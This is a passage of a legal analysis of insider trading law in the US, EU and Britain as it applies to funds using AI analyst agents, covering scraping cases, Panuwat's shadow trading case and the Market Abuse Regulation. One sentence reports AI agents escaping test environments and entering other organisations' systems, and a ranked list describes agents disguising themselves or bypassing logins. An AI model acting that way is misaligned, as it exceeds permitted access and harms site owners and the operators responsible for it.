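The early exposure of Twitter's results on 28 April 2015 is more like the OBR incident. Twitter planned to release them after the stock market closed, but Selerity, a company that uses software to extract market news from the web, found them on Twitter's investor relations site. It began posting them on Twitter at 3:07 p.m., while the shares were still trading. Revenue was $436 million, about $20 million less than analysts expected, and the shares ended the day 18 percent lower. Selerity wrote that there had been "No leak. No hack." A Nasdaq subsidiary that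 ran the site had exposed the release too soon.

No US authority is known to have brought charges against Selerity. The Estonians allegedly joined a private service under false pretences and kept what they found to themselves, whereas Selerity read a page that was briefly open to everyone and published the results. Publication did not affect whether the retrieval was deceptive, but it gave all of Selerity's readers a chance to trade. If a fund's agent had found the same page and quietly sold Twitter shares, the SEC would have had a much stronger reason to investigate, even if it had no better legal theory.

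Trading on information about a takeover bid carries more legal risk. Under the separate SEC rule on tender offers, a trader can be liable without deceiving anyone if she has reason to know that the information is nonpublic and came, even indirectly, from the bidder or the target. An unreleased bid announcement on the target's own server could well meet that test. A US fund that trades abroad also has to consider European and British law, under which liability depends on the nature of the information, not on whether the trader breached a duty.

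### Does "I agree" create a duty of confidence?

Even if an agent gets a document without lying, the fund may betray the source by trading on it, provided the fund owed the source a duty. SEC Rule 10b5-2, adopted in 2000, gives a non-exhaustive list of three situations that create a duty of trust or confidence for the misappropriation theory. In the first, the recipient agrees to keep the information confidential. In the second, the two sides have a history of sharing confidences, so the recipient should know that the source expects secrecy. In the third, the information comes from a spouse, parent, child or sibling, unless the recipient can show that there was no expectation of secrecy.

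Only the first is likely to matter for a website. Most public websites' terms forbid copying, automated visits or commercial use, but they don't require readers to keep the contents secret. An agent that ignores a ban on scraping therefore doesn't breach a duty of confidence, though it may break a contract.

A private portal, however, such as a bank's online data room or an expert network's transcript library, may require visitors to agree to confidentiality before they see anything. Under a federal law on electronic signatures, a contract formed by a program can be valid as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. An agent that clicks "I agree" to open a document could therefore bind its operator to confidentiality terms that nobody at the fund has read.

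*SEC v. Cuban* shows that the effect of such a promise is uncertain. In 2004 the chief executive of Mamma.com, an internet search company, told Mark Cuban, an investor in the company, in confidence that it was about to sell new shares at a discount. According to the SEC, Cuban agreed to keep the news secret and complained, "Well, now I'm screwed. I can't sell." He then sold all 600,000 of his shares and avoided losses of more than $750,000. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2009, reasoning that a promise to keep a secret is not a promise not to trade on it, so someone who makes only the first promise and then trades has not deceived the source, regardless of the SEC's rule.

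The Fifth Circuit revived the case in 2010 because the complaint could be read as alleging that Cuban had agreed not to trade, as well as to keep the information secret. The court did not decide whether the rule goes too far. A jury cleared him in 2013. The judge's distinction between the two promises is logical, but few companies that share a secret with an investor would think he was still free to trade on it. A fund would be unwise to rely on that distinction, especially outside the Fifth Circuit. Terms that expressly forbid trading remove the doubt about what the source expected, and an agent can easily search for them.

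### What the scraping cases settle

Most lawsuits over automated access concern hacking, contract or copyright, not trading. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database, which he was entitled to use, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because a person "exceeds authorized access" only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to him. The Court described this as a test of whether the gates are "up or down", but left open whether a contract or policy can lower a gate or only a technical barrier can.

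That ruling gives a trader little protection. Nan Huang, the Capital One analyst, was also allowed into the database he misused, but he still committed securities fraud because he deceived the bank about what he was doing there.

In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that scraping pages that need no login probably isn't access "without authorization", even after the site has ordered the scraper to stop. hiQ had scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. The trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site. The case is good authority that reading a public page isn't hacking, at least in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, but it doesn't give scrapers a general right to ignore a site's terms.

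Recent AI cases have extended both lines of reasoning. Ziff Davis, a publisher, argued that OpenAI had broken copyright law's ban on getting round technical locks by ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected that claim and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which does not physically stop anyone. Reddit relies on what it presents as a real barrier in a suit it filed in October 2025 against Perplexity and several data-scraping companies. It accuses them of evading Google's defences against bots to copy Reddit posts from search results.

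Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that can log in to a customer's account and shop for them. Amazon complained that Comet disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted a preliminary order against Perplexity. She found that Comet probably had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's, and that it needed both. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit temporarily paused the order. If the appeals court accepts the judge's reasoning, a fund that pays for a database subscription may also need the database owner's permission before its agent can use the fund's login.

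These decisions mainly help establish what barrier an agent met and whether it had permission to pass. None of them settles when a trade based on scraped information is fraud. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems, so an operator cannot assume that its agent will stop at a barrier.

### From a linked page to a bypassed login

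The levels of access below run roughly from safest to most dangerous for a US fund that wants to trade on what its agent found.

1. The agent follows a link from a public page. How it got the information raises no problem, although the page may still contain something that another person leaked.
2. The agent reads an open page that robots.txt or the site's terms place off limits to automated visitors. The site's owner may sue for breach of contract, but the fund has not betrayed a confidence.
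3. The agent opens an unlisted file through an address that someone else has shared. If thousands of people have already downloaded the file, as they had with the OBR's by 12:07, the contents may well be public. If the link arrived in a private message from an employee, it is a tip, and *Dirks* applies.
4. The agent guesses an address and finds a document before its release. This was how people first reached the OBR's forecast. US law may allow the trade, but no court has clearly approved it, and a log of 520 failed requests would show that the operator was waiting for something unpublished. The agent should escalate the document to a compliance officer before anyone trades.
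5. The agent disguises itself to get past a block on automated visitors. The SEC could call the disguise a misrepresentation under *Dorozhko*.
6. The agent uses a genuine login for a purpose that the source has not allowed. Huang did this at Capital One, and the SEC accused the Estonian firm of doing it at Business Wire. The fund may be deceiving the source even though the password works.
7. The agent bypasses a login, by exploiting a flaw or by using someone else's password. Either is likely to be a crime under the hacking laws. Using another person's password is also plainly deceptive under *Dorozhko*, while exploiting a flaw may or may not be, and a fund should not trade on the results of either.

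## Panuwat and trading one company on news about another

In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the cancer drug company Medivation, learned that the company was about to be sold. He bought options in Incyte, another drug company, which had no part in the deal. Lawyers call this shadow trading, and the SEC's civil case against him was the first of its kind. If the SEC's theory survives his appeal, a fund whose AI analyst agent has read confidential information about one company may have to work out which other companies it must stop trading.

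### Seven minutes

Panuwat's job was to find companies for Medivation to buy. In 2016 he helped it resist a hostile bid from Sanofi, while its bankers sounded out twelve other possible buyers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023), Medivation's chief executive emailed Panuwat and twelve colleagues at 12:19 p.m. on 18 August 2016. He told them that "Picasso", the code name for Pfizer, really wanted the deal and wanted it that weekend. He also named a price.

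At 12:26 Panuwat started buying Incyte call options, and by 12:59 he had bought 578 for $116,905. Their strike prices were $80, $82.50 and $85, all above the market price. He accounted for 70 to 84 percent of that day's trading at each strike price. Pfizer's purchase of Medivation became public before the market opened on Monday 22 August, and Incyte's shares closed that day at $81.98, up 7.7 percent. Panuwat made $120,031 in all, though the SEC claimed a profit of $107,066.

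He said he did not remember receiving the email, and the SEC had no direct proof that he had opened it. But he sent other work emails later that day, and he had bought options only twice before. He first testified that he could not recall why he had bought the Incyte options, and later that he had thought the shares were undervalued after a steep fall. At the trial, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Jury Finds Defendant Liable in SEC Shadow Trading Case*, the SEC repeatedly asked him whether the timing was "just a coincidence".

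The jury found Panuwat liable on 5 April 2024, after an eight-day trial (SEC's *Jury Returns Verdict Finding Defendant Matthew Panuwat Liable for Insider Trading* (2024)). It deliberated for little more than two hours, according to the law firm Proskauer. In September Judge William Orrick refused a new trial and imposed the maximum penalty of $321,197, three times the profit the SEC had claimed. Lawyers' accounts differ on whether he also barred Panuwat from serving as an officer or director of a public company. Baker and Erroll (2024), in *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty*, write that he did. Freshfields' *Judge Upholds Jury Verdict in SEC's First "Shadow Trading" Case* (2024) reports that he granted two of the SEC's three requests and refused the bar. The Freshfields account is probably right because it is more specific.

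### Why Medivation's sale mattered to Incyte

The email did not mention Incyte. The SEC argued that it was still material to Incyte's investors because large drug makers wanted to buy mid-sized companies that already had a cancer drug on the market, and few were left. Once Pfizer had bought one of them, disappointed bidders might pay more for the rest.

People at the time had made the same connection. Medivation's finance chief had named Incyte as one of "very few" such companies, and its bankers treated the two as comparable. One analyst wrote in May 2016 that interest in buying Medivation "highlights the attractiveness" of Incyte. Another thought the shortage of good biotech companies would support Medivation's share price and, by implication, Incyte's. The SEC also pointed to the 7.7 percent rise. At trial, its expert presented event studies, which measure how far a share price moves on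 particular news beyond what the wider market explains.

Panuwat replied that the companies were fundamentally different because their main drugs treated different diseases and neither company's annual report seemed to list the other as a competitor. His expert's event study found that Incyte's price was poorly correlated with Medivation's and with takeovers in the industry, according to JD Supra's *Issue Lines Drawn in SEC Shadow Trading Case*. The SEC answered that Incyte's stock had risen when AbbVie bought another drug company, Pharmacyclics.

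Panuwat also noted that Incyte's shares had moved by at least 7.7 percent in a day more than 400 times. That is roughly one trading day in 20 since the shares began trading in 1993, so a move that size on the day of the announcement is weak evidence of a link on its own. The analysts' reports are better evidence, because several predated the trade and none were written for the lawsuit.

Panuwat also argued that the email told him little that was new. The press had already reported a mid-August deadline for bids, and some reports named the bidders. But he conceded that the market did not yet know the final buyer, price or timing. Orrick added that information from an insider can be material and nonpublic even when it matches the rumours, because it is more reliable. An agent therefore can't clear a confidential document just by finding the same claim in a news story.

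### Three sources of duty

Panuwat had no relationship of trust with Incyte's shareholders, so the SEC relied on the misappropriation theory, which required it to show that he had deceived Medivation. It offered the jury three grounds for finding that he had, any one of which was enough.

One was Medivation's insider trading policy, which covered dealing in the shares of "another publicly-traded company, including all significant collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers or competitors". Panuwat argued that this list was complete and that Incyte was not on it. Orrick held that "including" normally introduces examples, so a jury could read the policy as covering any public company. Panuwat's reading has some force, since the list adds little if every company is covered. But the policy concerned only trades that used inside information, so even under the broad reading staff could still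 have invested without it.

The SEC also relied on a confidentiality agreement in which Panuwat had promised not to use Medivation's confidential information "except for the benefit of the Company". This ground seems stronger, because the promise does not depend on whose shares he bought. The remaining ground was a general duty that arises when an employer entrusts an employee with confidential information, even without a written agreement. According to Baker and Erroll, Orrick said in his ruling after the trial that the SEC did not have to show that Panuwat knew Medivation prohibited the Incyte trades.

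The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading* collects criticisms of the theory. Kayla Kershen argues that it makes federal liability depend on company policies, which vary widely. They do vary, but *O'Hagan* already made the source's permission decisive. J.W. Verret and Gregory Lawrence object that the theory discourages insiders from trading anything in their own industry, although their trades help make prices accurate. This is a real burden for executives, who nearly always know something confidential, but it seems less troubling for someone who buys short-term options seven minutes after an email about "Picasso".

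### The appeal

On appeal, Panuwat argues that Medivation's policy permitted the trades, so he had no duty to refrain and deceived nobody (Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Novel 'Shadow Trading' Case Lacked Key Piece, Exec Says* (2025)). He no longer disputes that the news was material to Incyte.

Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) describes the questions three Ninth Circuit judges asked when they heard the case on 11 June 2026. Judge Lawrence VanDyke called the SEC's reading of the policy a "stretch" and thought the wording clearly favoured Panuwat. He asked whether a written policy should override the general duty that comes from being entrusted with information. He also said that if one of the legal theories given to the jury was wrong, the case would have to go back for a new trial, because nobody could know which theory the jurors had relied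 on.

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen was more sceptical of Panuwat. She suggested that the drafters of the policy "knew what they were doing" when they wrote it broadly, and asked whether his lawyers had waited too long to raise the point about overriding. She also said any evidence that the two companies were competitors might be enough to save the verdict, even if one jury instruction was wrong. Akin Gump thinks a new trial is the most Panuwat is likely to win. The court had not published a ruling by early December 2026.

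### Which other companies should an agent restrict?

Public news creates no such problem. An agent that reads a press release about Medivation's sale and recommends Incyte is doing ordinary research. The problem arises when the fund has agreed to receive confidential information. Companies often show funds their plans before a private share sale or loan, a practice the industry calls "wall-crossing". The fund then usually puts the company on a restricted list, which stops its staff from trading the shares, or separates the staff who know the plans from those who trade.

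In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which supports neither side, the Managed Funds Association, AIMA and US Chamber of Commerce warned the Ninth Circuit about extending such lists to companies that the inside information does not mention. The trade groups object to Orrick's talk of a "market connection" between companies, arguing that fund managers could not tell in real time which unnamed companies were connected closely enough to restrict.

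An agent might try to solve this by restricting trading in every company whose daily share returns correlate strongly enough with those of the company the secret is about. Suppose a fund learns in confidence that Alder, a fictional mid-sized cancer drug company, is about to be sold at a high price. The table shows eight other companies in the sector.

| Company | Relation to Alder | Correlation with Alder | Likely move on the news |
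|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | Large rival | 0.60 | About 0 |
| Cedar | Supplier that makes Alder's drug | 0.52 | −2% |
| Dogwood | Gene therapy company | 0.46 | About 0 |
| Elm | Vaccine maker | 0.43 | About 0 |
| Fir | Customer that distributes Alder's drug | 0.38 | About 0 |
| Hazel | Mid-sized cancer company, a likely next target | 0.31 | +7% |
| Juniper | Generic drug maker | 0.26 | About 0 |
| Maple | Hospital equipment maker | 0.21 | About 0 |

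With a threshold of 0.2, the agent freezes all eight companies. At 0.3 it still freezes six, although the news would hardly affect four of them. At 0.5 it freezes only Birch and Cedar and lets the fund buy Hazel, the trade that parallels Panuwat's. No threshold freezes Hazel without also freezing at least five others.

Extending the restriction from each frozen company to its own neighbours makes the problem worse. Suppose Birch has a correlation of 0.57 with Dogwood and 0.53 with Elm, while Hazel has no correlation above 0.4 with any other company. At a threshold of 0.5, the agent would also freeze Dogwood and Elm, and would still miss Hazel however many times it repeated the step.

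The method fails because daily correlations mostly reflect days when the whole sector rises or falls. If Alder has a correlation of 0.75 with a sector index and Birch has one of 0.80, their shared exposure to the sector would by itself produce a correlation of 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, the full correlation in the table. That figure doesn't show what happens to Birch when someone acquires Alder. In the real case, if Panuwat's expert was right that Medivation and Incyte were weakly correlated, this kind of filter would probably have allowed his trade.

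A better approach is to look at how Hazel's shares reacted to similar news. Suppose that when buyers took over three comparable companies, Hazel rose by 6, 2 and 7 percent more than the sector, an average of 5 percent. If its shares typically move 3 percent a day for unrelated reasons, those reasons would typically move a three-day average by 3 ÷ √3, or about 1.7 percent. A 5 percent average is therefore fairly good evidence of a link. A single 5 percent rise would be much weaker evidence, and many sectors have had only one or two comparable takeovers. The agent would also need to search what analysts and bankers have written, as the SEC did, for companies they named as the next target.

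Working out which companies to restrict is the same task as working out which to buy. If an agent with Alder's confidential information searches for the shares most likely to jump, its results could be used to trade as Panuwat did, whatever the purpose of the search. The fund should give the task to a compliance agent that cannot pass its results to traders. The restricted list itself could also reveal the secret if staff saw several mid-sized cancer companies added overnight.

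The fund might not have to stop all work on Hazel. A separate agent that has never had access to the Alder file, or to notes and memory drawn from it, could keep researching Hazel from public sources. This is like separating staff who know a secret from staff who trade, and it works only if the human who approves the trades doesn't know the secret either.

### If the Ninth Circuit reverses

Panuwat has not challenged materiality on appeal, so even after a reversal, news about one company could probably still be material to another. A reversal would more likely change how an agent decides whether the fund has a duty. If the court holds that a written policy overrides any implied duty, the agent should start with the terms on which the fund received the secret. If those terms forbid trading in Alder but expressly allow trading in other companies, the fund could buy Hazel. The trade groups argue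 that this is already the law, because a fund that keeps to its agreement deceives nobody.

But if the terms let the fund use the information only to evaluate the deal, buying Hazel would still break them. Panuwat's confidentiality agreement had a similar restriction, so even a ruling that Medivation's trading policy did not cover Incyte might not clear him. If the court orders a new trial only because of a faulty jury instruction, it may not rule on the theory.

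If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow trading theory, but only the lower courts in its circuit will have to follow the ruling. Funds that deal with a company at arm's length could still argue that they owe it less than an employee does. They can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming in each agreement the companies they may not trade. An agent could then follow that list instead of guessing from correlations which companies are off limits.

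## European and British law, which looks at the information and not the duty

If Incyte's shares had traded in Frankfurt, the wording of Medivation's trading policy would hardly have mattered, because in the European Union a trader can commit insider dealing (the European term for insider trading) without breaching a duty to anyone. The main law is *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation (MAR). Its drafters wanted to put investors on an equal footing, which is close to the general duty the US Supreme Court refused to recognise in *Chiarella*.

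MAR covers shares and other instruments traded on EU markets, wherever the trader is. A New York fund that buys a German share in Frankfurt must comply with it, even if the fund's AI analyst agent runs on a server in Virginia.

### The four-part definition

Under Article 7, information is inside information about a share if:

1. it is precise;
2. it has not been made public;
3. it relates, directly or indirectly, to one or more issuers or financial instruments; and
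4. it would probably have a significant effect on the price if it became public.

Information meets the fourth condition if a reasonable investor would probably use it "as part of the basis of his or her investment decisions". *Insider Trading in European Law* (Langenbucher, 2024) describes this as very similar to the US materiality test. The word "indirectly" in the third condition makes shadow trading much simpler to judge than in the US. News of Medivation's sale could be inside information about Incyte if it was likely to move Incyte's price, whatever Panuwat had promised his employer.

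The requirement of precision has no direct equivalent in US insider trading law. Information is precise if it concerns something that exists, has happened or may reasonably be expected to happen, and is specific enough to support a conclusion about its possible effect on the price. In *Lafonta* (2015), the head of a French investment company that had built up a stake in Saint-Gobain argued that nobody could have known which way the price would move. The European Court of Justice (ECJ) held that information can be precise even if the direction of the move is unpredictable. An agent therefore can't conclude that a secret isn't inside information merely because it can't tell whether to buy or sell.

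The ECJ dealt with uncertain events in *Geltl* (2012), a case about the resignation of DaimlerChrysler's chief executive. He had discussed his departure with colleagues and board members before the company announced it in July 2005, and an investor who had sold his shares in the meantime sued. The court held that information about a future event can count as inside information if there is a "realistic prospect" that the event will happen. The probability need not be high, but a large potential effect on the price cannot make up for a remote probability.

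The test in *Geltl* differs from the balancing test in *Basic v. Levinson*. Suppose a share trades at €50 and there is a 10 percent chance that a bidder will pay €90. That chance is worth 0.10 × €40 = €4 a share, or 8 percent of the price, so a US court might well find it material. A European court would first have to decide whether 10 percent was a realistic prospect, without considering the size of the €40 gain. When *Geltl* returned to Germany, the courts there read the test as "more likely than not", which a 10 percent chance would fail.

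The ban on insider dealing might still apply to the trader, because a step towards an event can itself be inside information. If the target's board has hired a bank to negotiate, that fact is certain even if the deal is not. Since 5 June 2026, EU companies have had more freedom to keep such steps private. A&O Shearman's *EU MAR has moved on* explains that the reform changed companies' disclosure duties but not the definition of inside information or the ban on insider dealing. An agent may therefore come across more secrets that companies don't have to publish yet but that nobody may trade on.

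### Who may not trade

Article 8 forbids anyone with inside information to use it to buy or sell the instruments it concerns. It also forbids using the information to cancel or change an earlier order. An investor who learns of a secret takeover and cancels her order to sell can therefore break EU law, though she generally commits no offence in the US.

An operator can also break the law with an agent that only writes reports. It is unlawful to recommend a trade on the basis of inside information, even without revealing the information. If an agent reads a leaked sales figure and its operator sends clients a "sell" rating based on it, leaving the figure out of the report is no defence. A client who follows the recommendation is liable too if they know or ought to know that it was based on inside information.

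The ban applies to people who get the information as managers or shareholders, through their work, or through crime. It also applies to anyone else who has the information and "knows or ought to know" that it is inside information. Langenbucher's examples are a taxi driver who overhears a chief executive in the back seat and an airline passenger who glimpses a neighbour's laptop. European law bars both from profiting from what they learn, even though neither has promised anyone anything.

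Critics object that a ban on all informed trading discourages people from investigating companies, because they can't profit by trading on what they find. Poelzig and Dittrich (2024) describe this objection in *Insider Dealing by Outsiders in the US and EU*. They mention Wirecard, the German payments company whose false accounts came to light partly because a financial analyst and the *Financial Times* had raised suspicions for years. But they doubt that letting whistleblowers trade would get bad news out faster, since a whistleblower might delay publication until he could make the most money. They prefer rewards for reports that lead to sanctions.

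### Presumed use

In *Spector* (2009), a Belgian company changed the terms on which it was buying its own shares for a staff option scheme, and published good news a week later. A director objected that the regulator had not proved that the news caused the purchase. The ECJ held that a court may presume that someone who trades while possessing inside information has used it, but that the trader can rebut this presumption.

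Poelzig and Dittrich (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation* that an agent's operator possesses inside information once the agent has taken it in as input, even if no human has read it. A file that the agent could have opened but did not would not count. They think operators could hardly ever show that the information made no difference, because it is hard to reconstruct how a complex model reached its decision. Rerunning the agent without the information would provide some evidence, but a court might doubt that the second run reproduced the first closely enough.

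Article 9 lists situations in which possessing inside information does not by itself establish that a person used it. Market makers may continue their normal business, brokers may carry out clients' orders, and a trader may meet an obligation that she took on before learning the information. A bidder may use what it learns about a target to complete the takeover, provided the information is public or out of date by the time shareholders accept. An investor's knowledge of its own plan to trade does not stop it from trading. A regulator can still overcome any of these protections by showing that the trade had an illegitimate reason.

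The most useful protection for a fund covers companies with effective information barriers. To qualify, the company must ensure that neither the person who decided on the trade nor anyone who may have influenced the decision had the information. The article refers to "natural" persons, meaning humans, so it doesn't obviously cover an agent that decides by itself. Poelzig and Dittrich propose extending it to operators who take reasonable technical steps to keep inside information out of their systems, an approach they call "compliance by design". The proposal is sensible, because an operator can control what an agent reads more easily than it can explain what the agent concluded. But it is only a proposal by two scholars, and a court could read the article literally and limit the protection to decisions made by humans.

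### Why ordinary research is still legal

In recital 28, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the regulation's articles, the European Union states that work drawing on "publicly available data", such as an analyst's research or forecast, is not in itself inside information. A literal reading of Article 7 alone would forbid much good research. For example, a fund's forecast that an exercise bike maker's sales will fall 9 percent short of expectations may be precise and price-sensitive, and nobody outside the fund knows it.

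Poelzig and Dittrich explain the reasoning by distinguishing information that other investors do not have from information they cannot get. Anyone may count the cars outside a supermarket, or pay someone to do it, so an investor who hasn't bothered has no grounds for complaint. A leaked order book is different because other investors could not lawfully get it, however hard they tried.

Under an exception in the recital, a publication may be inside information until it appears if the market routinely expects it and it helps to set prices, or if it contains the views of a recognised commentator or institution. Suppose a research firm's monthly estimate of car sales regularly moves carmakers' shares by 3 percent. Even if the firm used only public registrations, someone who gets the estimate a day early and trades on it could be breaking the law. A fund whose agent's forecasts became that influential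 would have to be careful about trading just before it published them. In *Mr A* (2022), the ECJ similarly held that a forthcoming newspaper article can be precise information even if it only reports a rumour.

Recital 28 is weak protection for a whole industry to rely on, because recitals help judges interpret a regulation but are not binding, and this one doesn't define "publicly available". Poelzig and Dittrich want lawmakers to move the protection into the binding text. They argue that the test should be whether people can lawfully get the data, not how many can afford it.

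It is unclear whether exclusive data counts as publicly available. If a bank licenses anonymous card records to any fund that pays, the funds have a good argument that the records are public. But if it sells them to one fund and promises to refuse everyone else, other investors cannot get them. In the US, the bank's permission would largely settle whether the fund could trade on the records, but in the EU it might not be enough.

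### The British version

Britain kept its own copy of MAR after Brexit, still titled *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), with the same core definition of inside information as the EU's. The FCA enforces this civil regime and does not have to prove that a trader intended to commit market abuse.

British guidance protects research more clearly than recital 28. The FCA's *MAR 1.2 Market Abuse* lists signs that information is public. Among them are that it is available on the internet, even for a fee, that it is derived from other public information, or that people can observe it without infringing rights of privacy, property or confidentiality. This applies even if only someone with "above average financial resources, expertise or competence" could do the observing or analysis. The FCA gives the example of a train passenger who sees a factory on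 fire and tells his broker to sell the owner's shares. He is using public information, even if few other investors saw the fire.

Britain also has a separate criminal offence under the *Criminal Justice Act 1993*. Davis Polk's *Changes to the UK criminal insider dealing regime enter into force* reports that the maximum sentence is now ten years. The offence applies only to individuals and is narrower than the civil ban. The defendant must know that he has inside information and that it came, directly or indirectly, from an inside source, such as a director, an employee, a shareholder or someone with access through work. Under the Act, information derived from public information is itself public. A court may treat information as public even if people can get it only through diligence, expertise or observation, or by paying.

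A defendant has a defence under the Act if he can show that he would have made the same trade without the information. Evidence from rerunning an agent could be more useful under the Act than under the SEC's awareness rule.

### Does better analysis give an unfair advantage?

Some scholars worry that AI gives its users something close to an insider's advantage even when every input is public. Poelzig and Dittrich take the phrase "structural insider trading" from a 2016 article by Yadav on algorithmic trading. The argument has some appeal under a law meant to put investors on an equal footing. The AI company Dataminr reportedly detected the Volkswagen emissions scandal from Twitter messages three days before the market reacted. A private investor could in theory have read the same messages, but could not realistically have searched millions of them for the few that mattered.

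Poelzig and Dittrich reply that investors need equal access to information, not equal ability to use it. They add that data vendors sell many of the same feeds to anyone, and that fast analysis helps prices reflect the facts sooner. Their reply is convincing for research about companies. Investors have always differed in skill and money, and a rule against analyzing public documents too well would punish the work that makes prices accurate. It would also be nearly impossible to define how much analysis is too much.

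The case for a limit is stronger when an agent predicts other investors' orders. Suppose a pension fund has researched a company and wants a million shares. It buys 200,000 at €20, an agent detects the pattern and buys ahead of it, and the fund pays €20.20 for the other 800,000. The fund pays €160,000 more as a result, and the agent has discovered nothing new about the company. If this happens often, investors have less reason to do the research. Poelzig and Dittrich would therefore remove harmful order anticipation from recital 28's protection, but it would be difficult to distinguish such anticipation from ordinary study of market data.

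### Three findings under two laws

The table gives the likely results for a fund that trades on each of three kinds of finding. The first result assumes an employee of the fund overheard the remark and typed it into the agent's notes.

| Finding | Likely result in the US | Likely result in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A finance director's remark on a train that sales will be far below forecast | Lawful, if the listener owes nobody a duty | Unlawful |
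| Unpublished results at a web address the agent guessed | Possibly lawful, if the agent deceived nobody | Unlawful until the results are public |
| A sales estimate from satellite photographs of car parks | Lawful | Lawful, unless the market is waiting for the estimate |

A director who is overheard because he talks too loudly gains nothing by it, so under *Dirks* he has made no improper tip and the listener inherits no duty. In the EU, the ban on trading applies to the listener if he knew or should have known that he had heard inside information. In Britain, he could not rely on the FCA's example of a burning factory, because the fire is a public event and he overheard a private conversation about unpublished sales. He might also commit the British criminal offence, since he knows that his source is a director.

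If an agent found a company's unpublished results by guessing the file's web address, a US court would focus on whether the agent lied to get in, which would hardly matter in the EU. The fund might argue that the results were public because anyone could have typed the address, but recital 28 protects research based on public data, not a company's own secret figures. The argument would be stronger if many people had found the file, as thousands did with the OBR's forecast. A British prosecutor would also have to prove that the information came from an inside source. That would be difficult because nobody gave the fund the file, although the employee who uploaded it might count as an indirect source.

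The satellite estimate is the easiest of the three, as long as the pictures show what anyone could lawfully observe. Flying a drone over a factory's fence to photograph the yard might infringe the owner's rights, and an estimate based on those photographs would then lose much of its protection in Europe.

An agent that checked only for deception or a breach of duty would approve trading on the overheard remark, and its operator could break the law by making that trade in Frankfurt or London. An agent that applied only the European test could approve an illegal trade in New York. For example, an insider might sell the fund a tip about a very valuable takeover that has a 10 percent chance of happening. The tip could be too uncertain to count as precise in the EU but still be material in the US.

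The fund's location does not determine which law applies, and a share listed in both New York and Frankfurt can fall under both US and EU law. The agent therefore has to know where the share trades, how it got each piece of information, and whether other investors could lawfully have got it too. A cautious fund could follow the stricter law for each piece of information, but it would then give up some trades that US law allows, including any based on a story like the one Secrist told Dirks.

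## What the cases have in common and the tests an agent could apply

The table compares twelve US cases and one British incident.

| Case | What the trader or early reader knew | How they got it | Who was deceived or wronged | How important it was | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Gulf Sulphur (1968) | Rich drilling results | Through their jobs | The company's shareholders | Disputed | Insiders liable |
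| Chiarella (1980) | Names of takeover targets | From documents at a printing firm | Perhaps the bidders, but prosecutors did not put this to the jury | High | Conviction reversed |
| Dirks (1983) | A huge fraud | From insiders who wanted to expose it | Nobody, under the Court's test | Very high | Censure overturned |
| O'Hagan (1997) | A planned bid for Pillsbury | From his law firm | The firm and its client | High | Supreme Court sided with prosecutors |
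| Lohmus (2005–07) | Unreleased company news | With a crawler on a client login | Business Wire, allegedly | Varied | Settled |
| Dorozhko (2009) | IMS Health's earnings | By hacking, allegedly | The server's host, if the hacker posed as someone else | Shares fell 28% | SEC won unopposed |
| Cuban (2004–13) | A discounted share sale | From the chief executive, in confidence | Mamma.com, if he had agreed not to trade | He avoided losing over $750,000 | Jury cleared him |
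| Newman (2014) | Early earnings figures | Through a chain of tips | Dell and NVIDIA, according to prosecutors | High | Convictions reversed |
| Huang (2016–17) | Card sales at retailers | By searching his employer's database | Capital One | The main dispute | Liable |
| App Annie (2021) | App makers' confidential figures | Under promises it broke | App makers and subscribers | Not tested | Settled for $10.3 million |
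| Panuwat (2024) | His employer's coming sale | By work email | Medivation | Disputed at trial | Liable, appeal pending |
| Spagnuolo (2026) | Google's search rankings | From an internal tool, allegedly | Google, allegedly | Decided how the bets paid out | Charges pending |
| UK Budget forecast (2025) | The Budget's main figures | By guessing a web address | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | Could move bond prices | No further action by the FCA |

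Only two of the US cases, *Texas Gulf Sulphur* and Huang's, were mainly about whether the information was important enough to be material, though Panuwat also contested this at trial. Most of the others were about how the trader got the information or what someone had promised its source. Spagnuolo's lawyers mainly dispute whether the statutes cover his bets. The Supreme Court's leading rulings on materiality, *TSC* and *Basic*, were not insider trading cases.

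Chiarella and O'Hagan are the most similar cases. Both men learned the target of a takeover bid while working for a firm on the bidder's side, but only O'Hagan's prosecutors argued to the jury that he had deceived that side.

Two cases from 2026 also depend on access to nonpublic information. *SEC sues over $2.7 million in alleged insider trades from partner's laptop* (Romero, 2026) describes a retired professional soccer player who, according to the SEC, made about $2.7 million by trading on secrets from his partner's unlocked work laptop. InvestmentNews reports that the SEC recovered more than $500,000 in the case of the filing agent's employee who traded on companies' filings before they were published.

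The pattern partly reflects which cases the authorities choose to bring. They tend to pursue trades on mergers and earnings, where a defendant gains little by arguing that the information was trivial. An AI analyst agent spends most of its time on less significant facts, so it will be unsure whether a fact is material far more often than the courts are.

The pattern does not hold in the EU, where the nature of the information matters more than how the trader got it. The agent still has to know where its information came from, because European law protects research based on publicly available data.

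### Six checks, in order

The agent should first look up where the company's shares trade, because that determines which laws apply. It can then check each item as follows.

1. Identify the source. The agent records who published or supplied the item, when it arrived and what led the agent to it. This is a factual look-up. A figure with no traceable origin, such as one that a manager has typed into the chat, counts as doubtful.
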